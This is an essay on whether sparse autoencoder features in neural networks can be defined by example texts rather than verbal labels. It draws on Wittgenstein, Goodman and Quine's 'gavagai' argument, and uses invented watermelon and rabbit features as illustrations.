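# Defining a neural network's features by examples instead of words

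## What a feature is, and how examples can stand in for a label

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network, and much of it studies one feature at a time. A feature is a measurable component of the network that takes a value, its activation, on every input. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describe it with a short verbal label, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". They could instead show the reader those inputs without a label. Philosophers call this an ostensive definition, which explains a term by pointing to instances of it, as people do with colour words. How well this works for features depends partly on what sort of thing a feature is.

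### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on it. A neuron is one position in a list produced along the way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it more precisely as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward part, and counts it as active on an input when its value for that input is positive.

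Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few of the properties occur at once.

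If that is right, the units worth labelling are the combinations, and one has to find them first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, with **x** for the list of activations at one token,

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

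where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction (one recipe for combining neurons) and fᵢ(**x**) is the activation of feature i, the amount of that direction present. The SAE computes this amount with a short formula:

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, [W(**x** − **b**₁) + **b**₂]ᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights W, the directions and the constants so that the sum comes close to the original **x**, while a penalty on the total activation keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given token. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. A human rater scored samples of features and neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features much easier to understand.

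### From strong examples to a sentence

The standard way of labelling dates from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and described the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the numbers for the procedure. GPT-4 first receives the five 64-token text excerpts that activate a neuron most and writes an explanation, which serves as the label. It then receives only the explanation and fresh text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

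Cunningham and colleagues applied this to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 fragments with the highest activations and showed GPT-4 five of them. For scoring, they used five more strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Using only random fragments would have been fairer, but most features are so rare that ten random fragments (640 tokens) would probably contain no strong activation.

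Later versions mostly replace the 0-to-10 prediction with a yes-or-no question, which is cheaper. Paulo, Belrose and two colleagues introduced two such tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, a model given the label judges whether any token in a passage activates the feature; in fuzzing, it judges whether one highlighted token does. The pipeline in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) showed GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples of each feature and processed 540 features for about $50, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a similar existing method for image models, in which the explaining model sees the images with the highest total activation, sometimes with the inactive regions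 blacked out.

The prompt in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the labelling model texts that strongly activate a unit and asks for the topics and concepts "that they share in common". It then supplies texts that do not activate the unit at all, so that the model can rule out any candidate that also appears in those. The prompt thus defines the feature by ostension, or pointing to examples. The model then writes a sentence guessing what the feature is, and human readers often see only that sentence.

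### Stopping before the sentence

So defining features by examples is less radical than it first sounds. Writing a label already requires someone or something to look at examples and work out what they have in common. The proposal is to show readers the examples and let them work it out themselves.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) makes the most direct case for letting examples stand in for a label. Paulo and Belrose object to the assumption that an interpretable feature (they write "latent") must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words". They count a feature as interpretable if a human can "*intuitively*" understand its meaning and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones. The conference version (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) drops the mention of intuition and counts a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish the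 two kinds of example without producing an explanation. The later definition is easier to work with, since one can count how often people sort new inputs correctly, and it is hard to see how one would count intuitions. It also claims less, because someone might sort the inputs well by surface resemblance without grasping anything that could be called a meaning.

In the intruder test, a judge sees four examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. People did well above chance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later used the same format on a biomolecular model.

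The practical argument for using examples is that a written label makes the feature harder to measure. To get a label from a model, an experimenter has to choose how many examples to show and of which kind, how to mark the activating tokens, whether to let the model reason first, and how long the answer may be. Each of these choices can change the label's score. If the label predicts badly, the experimenter can't tell whether the feature has no clear pattern or the model described a clear pattern badly.

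The philosophical argument for using examples is that some features may have no accurate short description. OpenAI raised this worry about its own method in 2023, noting that a neuron's behaviour might be too complex to describe briefly, or that the neuron might represent a single concept humans have no words for. Any short label for such a feature would be wrong in some cases, but a set of real examples avoids this error because each example did activate the feature.

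Even a decent label leaves things out. Paulo and Belrose illustrate the usual pipeline with a feature that activates on "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since", and is labeled "Units of measurement". A number comes before the unit in every snippet, but the label omits this. A reader with only the label would expect the feature to activate on "sold by the kilogram" too, while a reader with the snippets would have some reason to doubt it.

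Labels also have advantages over examples. The snippets do not settle whether the number matters, while a label, right or wrong, makes a claim about this that anyone can test. People can also search a million labels by keyword, and two people who read the same label at least start from the same words, whereas two people who look at the same snippets may form different ideas and never find out. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that when we define a word by pointing at examples, a learner can take the pointing in more than one way, and this seems to apply whether the learner is a person or GPT-4. Removing the label removes one source of error, but somebody still has to interpret the examples.

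### What fixes an extension, and what lets a reader recover it

To say what a reader could get right or wrong here, one needs the notion of an extension. The extension of a concept is everything to which it applies. For a feature, it is the set of all inputs that activate it above a stated threshold θ:

E(θ) = { inputs x : f(x) > θ }

The choice of threshold affects how well a label fits a feature. One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to text in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active at all. Arabic script accounts for only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature, but 98% of those with an activation above 5. "The Arabic-script feature" therefore describes the extension very well at a high threshold and less accurately at a threshold of zero. The feature also misses some Arabic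 text, such as several occurrences of the prefix that corresponds to "the", where a different feature is active instead.

In these terms, a label is a hypothesis about an extension. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to a certain concept. They find that even GPT-4's most confident labels have high error rates. Feldhus and Kopf, in a survey of how researchers grade labels, call the two conditions purity and coverage. A label is pure if it includes only inputs the feature responds to, and it has full coverage if it includes every such input.

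It is easy to confuse the question of what makes an input belong to an extension with the question of how a reader who does not yet know the extension can work it out.

The network's computation determines a feature's extension, the set of texts it applies to, exactly. The network reads a text and produces an internal state, and the SAE's formula turns that state into a number that is either above the threshold or not. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that researchers can record every neuron at once and test the network's response to any input they like. Examples and labels play no part in this computation. Five snippets may not tell a reader whether a feature covers fruit or food, but that doesn't make the feature itself vague.

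The extension of an SAE feature is exact only relative to a particular SAE, and a second SAE may not contain the same feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 70% of features differed between training runs on the same model and data. In five of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, between 47% and 63% of features had a close match in another run. Among the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, only 5% to 11% did. This variation makes it doubtful how much some features reveal about the model, but it does not make any feature's extension less definite.

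The weights completely determine which inputs activate a feature (its extension), but a reader cannot tell from a row of several hundred numbers that the feature responds to Arabic script. Running the network on every input is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10³⁰⁰ different fragments of 64 tokens. The reader instead gets a label, some examples, or both. Using these to judge new inputs is called projection. We can compare labels, examples and mixtures of the two by how often the reader's judgments about new inputs match the network's actual activations.

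It is also possible to know which inputs activate a feature without knowing what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. The activating examples would look the same in both cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about a newer method, in which one network describes an internal state in a sentence and another rebuilds the state from that sentence. The sentence may identify the state without containing anything about what the state does.

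### A feature with five snippets about watermelon

An invented case will help to keep these notions apart. Suppose an SAE contains a feature whose five strongest text snippets are these:

1. "cut the watermelon into wedges and passed them round the pool"
2. "watermelon seeds all over the picnic blanket"
3. "a cold watermelon in the cool box and the beach an hour away"
4. "selling watermelon from a truck in the July heat"
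5. "ate watermelon on the porch until the fireflies came out"

At least five readings fit. The feature might respond to the word "watermelon", to the fruit under any name, to fruit in general, to food, or to summer scenes, in which watermelon happens to be common. All five snippets belong to all five extensions, so no amount of staring at them will tell the extensions apart. New texts do:

| New text | The word | The fruit | Fruit in general | Food | Summer scenes |
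|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a watermelon-pink lipstick" | active | – | – | – | – |
| "una rodaja de sandía" (Spanish for a slice of watermelon) | – | active | active | active | – |
| "peeled a pear by the fire in January" | – | – | active | active | – |
| "a bowl of lentil soup" | – | – | – | active | – |
| "sunburnt children flying a kite on the beach" | – | – | – | – | active |

Anyone with access to the network can run these five texts through it and read the activations. A reader who has only the snippets must project from them to other texts, and most people would probably pick the fruit, or perhaps the word, without much thought. The snippets don't force that choice, which comes from the reader's similarity space, the sense of which things resemble each other that a learner starts with or acquires.

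A language model labelling this feature might well write "mentions of watermelon". That label would exclude the soup and the kite, which is helpful if those exclusions are correct. It would leave unclear whether the lipstick and the Spanish slice count, because "mentions of watermelon" can mean the word or the fruit. And if the model had chosen the wrong interpretation, a person who saw only the label could not notice that all five snippets involved summer.

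The list of readings also takes for granted that the strongest snippets are typical of the rest. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples, but respond to a mixture of things at weaker activations. The watermelon feature, for example, could also respond to Korean text at half strength.

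## Wittgenstein on pointing and on explaining by examples

A reader who has only the five watermelon snippets is roughly in the position of someone learning a word from a teacher who can only point. In remarks 28 to 36 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) argues that pointing alone never settles what a word means. Some forty remarks later, he defends teaching by examples as a perfectly good method. Anyone who cites him for or against exemplar sets has to address both passages.

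### Two nuts and a blue vase

Suppose a teacher defines the number two by pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact, but the learner may still take "two" as a name for this particular group of nuts. She might also make the opposite mistake, and hear a numeral when the teacher wanted to name the group. If the teacher points to a person and says his name, she could take it for the word for a colour, a race or even a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case". This is so even when the teacher points carefully and picks a good example. Two nuts are as good an example of two as anything, but they are also nuts, brown and lying together, and the gesture looks the same whichever of these aspects the teacher has in mind.

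The obvious fix is to name the aspect, as in "This number is called 'two'" or "This colour is called 'sepia'". Wittgenstein agrees that this sometimes prevents a misunderstanding, because "colour" shows the learner what kind of word "sepia" is. But she has to understand "colour" already, and someone once had to explain that word to her too. Whether she needs the extra word depends on the circumstances and on what she knows. If the lesson is about colours, pointing may be enough.

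He compares this with chess. Holding up a piece and saying "This is the king" explains how to use it only to someone who already knows the rules and only needs to learn which piece is the king, or who has at least played or watched other games and so knows what a piece in a game is.

Wittgenstein asks what pointing to a thing's shape, rather than its colour or number, consists in. His question answers the objection that the learner needs no such mastery, only a correct guess about which of these the teacher is pointing to. He suggests pointing to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour, then to its number. We want to say that we *meant* something different each time, or concentrated on something different. People attending to the colour of a blue vase may put up a hand to hide its outline, and people attending to its shape may trace it or screw up their eyes until the colour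 blurs. But none of these things happens every time, and even if one did, it would not be enough to settle what the person was pointing to. A teacher might always follow the outline with his eyes when he defines "circle", and a learner might see this and even feel what he feels, yet still go on to use the word for something else. How she took the definition shows later, for example in what she points to when someone asks her for a circle.

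For Wittgenstein, a gesture counts as pointing to an object's shape because of what happens before and after it, much as moving a piece of wood counts as a chess move only within a game. Because we can't find one bodily act that singles out the shape, we are tempted to assume that a mental act does. He thinks our way of talking creates this temptation.

Long before Wittgenstein, Augustine discussed this difficulty with his son Adeodatus in the dialogue *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), which Motloch (2024), in *Signs, language and knowledge in Augustine's De Magistro*, dates to around 389. A finger can show a wall or its colour. A teacher could explain "walking" by getting up and walking, but the learner may not be able to tell walking from hurrying, or may not realise that the walk is an answer. Noone (2020), in *Augustine on Words, Signs, Thought, and Things in De Magistro*, adds that the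 learner may take any peculiarity of the performance for part of what the word means. Yet Augustine also thinks that a person can learn bird-catching just by watching someone do it.

Wittgenstein opens his book with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions* about learning words from elders who pointed at things, and treats it as an oversimplified picture of language. Augustine and Wittgenstein may be closer than that opening suggests. *The Ambiguity of the Ostensive Definition* argues that neither rests his account of language on ostensive definition. Motloch also compares them with W. V. Quine's example of a foreign word that speakers utter when a rabbit runs past.

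### Better samples and more of them

Wittgenstein argues that even a sample with few irrelevant properties can be understood in more than one way. He allows that there are such samples, like a schematic leaf without the quirks of any particular leaf, or a slip of pure green. But the leaf is a schema only if someone uses it as one, and she could equally take it for the shape of one rather plain leaf. The green slip could stand for everything greenish or only for pure green. It must also have some shape, so a rectangular slip could be a sample of green rectangles, and an irregular slip could be a sample of irregularity.

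The same would happen to a researcher who searched the feature's activations for a cleaner watermelon snippet. "The watermelon was heavy" has no pool or fireflies, but it is still in English and still about a fruit and something to eat, and it now mentions weight.

Adding more examples has its own limit, which Wittgenstein illustrates with a pupil who is learning to write number series. The pupil has passed every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to carry on adding 2 beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He seems to have understood the order as other people would understand an order to start with steps of 2 and lengthen the step by 2 at every thousand. If s(n) is the amount to add to the number n, the two rules are:

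- the teacher's: s(n) = 2 for every n
- the pupil's: s(n) = 2 for n below 1000, 4 from 1000 up to 2000, 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on

They agree on every step in the lessons. Another example at 700 would not reveal the difference. One at 1000 would reveal this pupil's mistake, but not that of a pupil who changes his step at 5000. (Goodman's invented colour word "grue" relies on a similar switch.) The pupil understands the aspect, since he knows the lesson is about numbers and that he has to continue the series. He goes wrong in the projection from old cases to new ones.

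The teacher will want to say that he always meant 1002 to come after 1000. Wittgenstein lets him say so, as long as the teacher doesn't imagine that his mind had already run through the steps. He probably never thought of the step from 1000 to 1002, and he certainly didn't think of all the others, since there are infinitely many. "I meant 1002" means something like "if you had asked me, I would have said 1002".

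Wittgenstein likens the pupil to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. The gesture itself doesn't determine which way to look, and pointing works because people hardly ever look towards the wrist.

### Teaching by examples

Wittgenstein nevertheless defends explaining words by examples. He asks what board games, card games, ball games and a child's bouncing a ball off a wall have in common, and finds no feature shared by all of them. Competition, luck, skill and amusement are each present in some games and absent from others. He calls this pattern "family resemblances", after the way build, gait and eye colour overlap among relatives. We explain the word "game" by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. In remark 71, he says that giving examples is not an indirect method we use "in default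 of a better". The teacher wants the learner to use the examples in a certain way, not to find in them a common property that the teacher can't put into words. Wittgenstein adds that a general definition "can be misunderstood too".

Labellers are usually prompted to say what a feature's texts have in common. That is the wrong question if the texts form a family of this kind. There may be no good answer, and a labeller who has to give one will probably write something too narrow or too broad. A set of examples can show the family without implying that all its members share one property.

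Wittgenstein also distinguishes several cases of "seeing what is common". One can show someone multicoloured pictures that all contain a patch of yellow ochre, and she can point to the patch in each. Or one can show her different shades of blue and call what they have in common "blue", though no single shade recurs. In the watermelon snippets, the word "watermelon" is like the ochre patch, because a reader can find it in every one. The reading "fruit in general" is more like the shades of blue.

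Wittgenstein describes how ordinary teaching brings a learner to use examples correctly. If the learner lacked even the concepts "same" and "regular", Wittgenstein would show him colours, lengths and shapes that are the same, get him to find and produce others, and have him continue a pattern, encouraging him or holding him back. In doing this, Wittgenstein says, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself."

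An imagined critic replies that the learner must still guess the essential thing, the teacher's intention. Wittgenstein answers that the teacher gives her every explanation he could give himself. If several readings occur to her, she can ask which one he means, and he can answer. Usually no such question comes up. The start of a series can be continued in many ways, but that doesn't mean anyone hesitated between them. Most people who are told to "add 2" write 1002 after 1000.

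Wittgenstein makes the general point with a signpost. If people had to interpret every signpost before following it, they would have to interpret the interpretation as well, and would never set off. They follow signposts because there is a custom of doing so, and other people have trained them in it. So there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an *interpretation*", and people show that they have grasped the rule by what they go on to do.

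Much of this also applies to features. Someone who reads the five snippets already knows a language, so she is better placed than the child Augustine describes. She sees that the feature is about watermelons, probably without weighing five hypotheses, and applies it to new cases in much the same way as most other readers would.

Unlike the word "game", a feature has an exact boundary at any given threshold, however readers interpret the examples. Nobody has drawn such a boundary around games, so a teacher who explains the word by examples isn't holding one back. A thousand people could agree that a feature's snippets stand for watermelon under any name, and the feature could still be inactive on "una rodaja de sandía". Agreement like this helps make a use of "game" correct, but with a feature it only tells us about the readers. The examples therefore communicate less than there is to know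 about the feature, and the person who displays them may not know the rest either.

Wittgenstein's learner also gets much more than a static list of five snippets. She tries things out, someone corrects her, and she can ask questions. Access to the network restores part of this, because the reader can write a new sentence, predict whether the feature will be active and look at the result. She will learn whether "a watermelon-pink lipstick" activates it, but not why, which a human teacher could have told her.

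### What a tailor's swatch refers to

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman came at the question from art. He set out a theory of samples in *Languages of Art*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* dates to 1968 and counts among the turning points in analytic writing about art. His standard example is the small piece of cloth in a tailor's book. The swatch has a colour, a weave, a texture and a pattern. It also has a size and a shape. All of these are equally properties of the cloth, but the swatch is a sample only of the first four. Goodman calls the relation exemplification, and it has two parts:

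x exemplifies property P if x has P and x also refers to P.

Size does not meet the second condition. A customer who orders five square yards of cloth "like this" would not expect to receive a hundred little pieces, each the size of the swatch. Goodman returns to samples in *Ways of Worldmaking*, where he devotes a separate section to what makes a sample fair.

The customs of the trade, not anything in the cloth itself, determine which properties a cloth sample refers to and which it merely has. A tile in a builder's showroom may well be a sample of its own size, because people buy tiles by the piece.

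A convention can tell readers which shared properties of an exemplar set to ignore. Paulo and Belrose limit every example in their intruder test to 32 tokens, so all the examples share a length. A reader who didn't know about the limit might wonder whether the feature responds to short passages, but one who does know will ignore the length, as the customer ignores the size of the swatch.

Textor (2008) agrees that Goodman was describing something real but finds several flaws in his account. Textor proposes to explain exemplification through communicative intention instead, following the philosopher H. P. Grice's idea that one communicates by giving the audience reason to recognise what one intends. That seems right for the tailor, who puts the cloth in the book so that customers will see that he is offering the colour and the weave.

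If Textor is right, exemplar sets are odd samples. Somebody intends the whole display to show what activates the feature, but a program picked the snippets by sorting texts by activation, so nobody chose watermelons over pears to make a point. A learner can reason that a human teacher who wanted to explain "fruit" would have included a pear, but a reader of the five snippets can't appeal to a teacher's purpose. If she can infer anything from the absence of pears, it is about the feature and the collection of texts.

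### What highlighting settles

Highlighting is probably the convention that interpretability researchers use most. Paulo and Belrose put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose the brackets enclose only the word "watermelon" in all five watermelon snippets.

Readers who know the convention can now discard several possibilities. They already knew that a feature takes a value on every input, so they would not have taken it for a proper name for these five texts, as the learner did with the nuts. The brackets also show them where in each text the feature is active. A feature that responded to signs of summer wherever they occurred should have been active on "pool", "picnic", "July" or "fireflies", and this one wasn't. If the brackets had enclosed those words instead, readers could have kept the summer reading and discarded the four about watermelons, fruit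 and food.

The brackets don't rule out one version of the summer reading, in which the feature is active on "watermelon" only when the surrounding text is summery. To rule it out, a reader needs to know that GPT-type models process text from left to right, so their state at one token can't depend on later tokens. In all five snippets the summery words come after "watermelon", so the feature was active before any sign of summer appeared, unless there was one just before the point where the program cut the text.

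The word, the fruit, fruit in general and food all remain possible meanings, because each is present exactly where the brackets are. Highlighting is like the teacher's eyes following the outline of the circle. It shows more precisely where to look, but it doesn't show which aspect of the thing found there is relevant.

The same problem arises in biology, with amino acids in place of words. The intruder test in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* lists the exact residues (the amino acids in a protein chain) on which the feature is active and also marks them in the sequence. The judge's instructions still have to mention several things that the marked residues might share. They could be the same amino acid, belong to the same biochemical type by charge, size or tendency to repel water, or sit in similar stretches of the protein. The instructions recommend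 starting with the simplest possibility, that they are the same amino acid.

This is a convention about aspects. It may well make judges more consistent, but it doesn't make the simplest reading true. Applied to the watermelon snippets, it would favour the word "watermelon" over the fruit, which would be a mistake if the feature is also active on the Spanish word "sandía".

A convention also works only for those who have learned it. Paulo and Belrose tried a judge that takes less compute, a small embedding model. It turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They think such a model is unlikely to understand what the brackets mean. The brackets also do not always mean the same thing in their intruder test. Paulo and Belrose bracket random tokens in the intruder, because it would otherwise be the only example without brackets. A judge therefore sees brackets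 in all five examples, but those in the intruder do not point to anything.

### Whether words do any better

A defender of exemplar sets can reply that Wittgenstein's argument also applies to words. If every sign allows several interpretations, then so does a verbal label, and words have no advantage over examples in principle.

This is correct in principle, and Wittgenstein says so. Suppose someone clarifies "watermelon" as "the fruit, not the word". It is still unclear whether that includes watermelon juice, a painting of a watermelon, or the sentence "it was green outside and red inside, with black seeds". A longer label could settle these cases but would raise others. There is no final definition that needs no further explanation. We stop explaining when people use the word in the same way, whether we explain it with definitions or with examples.

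But words and examples can be equal in principle and still differ greatly in practice. Wittgenstein's signpost shows why: a sign is usable because people have a regular custom of using it. English speakers have used the word "fruit" for centuries, correcting each other's use of it and arguing about cases like tomatoes, and anyone who writes "fruit" on a label benefits from that history. Nobody has used these five snippets as a sign before, so their readers have to rely on general habits of looking for similarities and whatever they know about brackets.

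The label can also rule out a reading that the snippets leave open. All five snippets fit both "fruit" and "food", but the two words are used according to different customs, so writing one excludes the other reading. The word "colour" likewise excludes other readings in "This colour is called 'sepia'", and researchers can add such an aspect word to a set of examples for the same purpose.

A word has this advantage only if its customary use roughly matches the feature. If a feature groups inputs in a way that no human practice does, the reader will follow the customary use of the nearest word and confidently make mistakes about the feature. Examples are less likely to give her that false confidence, though she may still think of the same word on her own.

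Wittgenstein asks us to compare knowing and saying three things: how many feet high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. He remarks that anyone who finds it strange that a person could know something and be unable to say it is thinking of cases like the mountain's height. In objecting to labels, Paulo and Belrose are in effect suggesting that some features are more like the clarinet's sound. The best way to explain that sound is to play a clarinet, but it still helps to tell the listener to attend to the tone and ignore the tune.

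## Quine and Putnam on what a sample refers to

The American philosopher W. V. Quine treated learning from examples as ordinary induction, like learning what weather to expect after a red sunset. Enough pointing will usually teach a person when to use a word, but Quine argued that for many words some uncertainty remains no matter how often the teacher points. His example, the invented word "gavagai", is now a standard reason to doubt that pointing can define anything. Whether this doubt applies to features depends on what one wants to know about them.

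### Pointing at a river

Quine explained the inductive part in "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis" (1950), reprinted in *From a Logical Point of View* (1953). In his example, a teacher who stands beside the river Cayster in Lydia and says "This is the Cayster" points at only a momentary stage of the river, which Quine labels *a*. Two days later she can point at another stage of the same river, *b*. By then the water molecules that made up *a* have moved downstream, half of them scattered about the Aegean, and Quine labels this dispersed water *c*. The stages *a* and *b* belong to one river, while *a* and *c* belong to one body of water. So a single gesture at *a* could indicate the river, the water, or any of countless odder collections that include *a*.

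A learner who knows what rivers are would understand if the teacher said "this river", just as Wittgenstein's learner understood "this colour". If the learner doesn't know what rivers are, the teacher can point at *b* and say "This is the Cayster" again. Since *b* isn't a stage of the same water, "the Cayster" can't be the name of the water. More pointings rule out more readings but never all the wrong ones. The learner still finds the right one, with the help of what Quine calls "his own tendency to favor the most natural groupings". Quine thinks people learn "red" in much the same way.

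Quine adds that the teacher has to point at various places along the river, and on various dates, or the learner will have no representative basis for guessing how far the river extends. The usual exemplar set lacks this variety. A program picks the five texts with the highest activations, which is like always pointing at the same deep pool. Someone who learns the feature from those texts may have a firm idea of what activates it strongly but be wrong about what activates it weakly.

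Quine's later essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) traced the preference for natural groupings to an "innate flair". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The animal must have found some things more alike than others before any training, or it could never have formed a habit. Quine calls this ordering a quality space. It is the innate part of the similarity space that a learner brings to the examples.

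Quine distinguishes sharply between using this sense of similarity to learn words and using it to learn about nature. A child who generalises from a few yellow things will probably use the word as the adults who taught him do, because he and they have inherited nearly the same sense of similarity. Quine calls the success of this induction "a put-up job". Induction about nature lacks this advantage, and things that strike us as alike may behave quite differently. Quine partly explains why they so often behave alike by appealing to natural selection, since animals whose groupings led to bad predictions tended to die before they bred.

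For Quine's purposes, reading an exemplar set is closer to learning about nature than to learning a word, even though it feels like learning a word. The network's weights set the feature's boundary, and they did not inherit the reader's quality space. Natural selection also did not shape that quality space to predict what activates an SAE feature. A better reason for optimism is that language models learn from human writing, which reflects how people group things, so many features may follow human groupings. Whether they do has to be measured, and experiments on human similarity alone can't settle it because they test only people, not the network's features.

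### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The problems with pointing described so far are ordinary problems of induction, and more evidence helps with them, but it doesn't help with the problem raised in Quine's "gavagai" argument.

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on various occasions. Quine lets her work out which local words mean yes and no. With enough patience she learns which situations lead speakers to agree and which lead them to disagree. Quine calls this pair of collections the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai". The half that consists of agreements looks a lot like a feature's extension, with agreement in place of an activation above the threshold:

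A = { situations s : speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" in s }

The researcher has an easier job than the linguist. She can run any text through the network and get a number every time.

According to Quine, even if the linguist has learned the entire stimulus meaning of "gavagai", she can't tell whether it applies to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits, such as a leg still on its animal. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at all of them. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question, because she would have to translate "is the same as", and the local phrase might instead mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". She can make the answers fit any of the three translations of "gavagai" by adjusting her translation of that phrase.

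Quine also discusses a more everyday problem that is easy to confuse with this one. The local people may know of a fly that hovers around rabbits, and may agree to "Gavagai?" at a half-seen shape in the grass because they noticed the fly. The fly affects when they agree, so the linguist could discover its influence by watching for cases with a fly and no rabbit. A feature that is a little more active when the word "hutch" comes earlier in the sentence would be the same sort of case.

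In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine explains why "rabbit" is harder to learn from examples than Wittgenstein's "sepia". A learner can pick up "sepia" by induction alone, though she may need many lessons to rule out shapes and materials and to find out how far the shade may vary. Like "water", "sepia" applies to however much of the stuff is there, whereas "rabbit" divides what it applies to into units. To master "rabbit", the learner has to know where one rabbit ends and another begins. No amount of pointing can teach her this, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part of a rabbit.

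Now take an invented feature that seems to be about rabbits, and write down what five readings predict:

| Text | Rabbits | Undetached rabbit parts | Rabbit stages | Small furry animals | The word "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a rabbit crossed the lawn" | active | active | active | active | active |
| "un lapin dans le jardin" (French for a rabbit in the garden) | active | active | active | active | – |
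| "a hamster asleep in its wheel" | – | – | – | active | – |
| "a Volkswagen Rabbit with a flat tyre" | – | – | – | – | active |

A few tests separate the last two readings. But the columns for rabbits, parts and stages are identical, and adding rows will never change that, because any text that presents a rabbit also presents its parts and its current stage.

Texts differ from scenes in that a writer can mention an ear or a paw without using the word "rabbit". A feature that was active on "her long ears twitched" and inactive on "rabbit" would be about rabbit parts in the ordinary sense, and a few sentences would be enough to show this. Quine's stranger alternative is that a feature active on the word "rabbit" itself, in exactly the places we expect, stands for undetached rabbit parts.

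Some of the difference between stuff and units shows up in activations, because English grammar marks it. In the watermelon snippets, "a cold watermelon" treats watermelons as units, while "ate watermelon on the porch" treats watermelon as stuff. A feature could be active on one use and not the other, and anyone with access to the network could check. But checking activations can't settle whether a feature that is active on "a cold watermelon" stands for a whole melon or for the parts of one.

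The strict puzzle therefore concerns what a feature represents and doesn't affect predictions of when it fires. A reader who only wants to sort new inputs into active and inactive may sort some wrongly if she confuses fruit with food, but not if she confuses rabbits with undetached rabbit parts. In his essay on the river, Quine offers a rule for such situations. If nothing we want to say in a given discussion distinguishes two things, we should treat them as one there. For example, an economist who only makes claims that hold equally of everyone on the same income may as well talk about income groups. By the same rule, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" count as one reading in a discussion of activations alone.

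### Evans on white rabbits

Many researchers want to know more than when a feature fires, and for them the British philosopher Gareth Evans's reply to Quine is more useful than Quine's rule. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Evans argues that Quine's linguist considers words too much in isolation. A good theory of a language has to explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, and some of the rival readings of "gavagai" explain this better than others.

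Suppose the speakers also have a word that they apply to snow, milk and white huts, and they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and the other word means "white", then the foot is a white gavagai. But suppose the speakers refuse to call this animal a white gavagai, and accept the phrase only for rabbits that are white more or less all over. Reading "gavagai" as "rabbit" directly predicts this.

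A defender of the rabbit-part reading can say that the colour word means "part of a white rabbit" when it goes with "gavagai", but he then has to explain why it means something else when it goes with "hut". He will have to bring in whole rabbits anyway to say which parts count. Evans takes this as a reason to prefer whole rabbits from the start, though it does not prove that no rival scheme could work. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2007) lists Evans and Jerry Fodor among those who have offered counterexamples to Quine, and Crispin Wright among those who have suggested repairs. Williams complains that the debate lacks detail.

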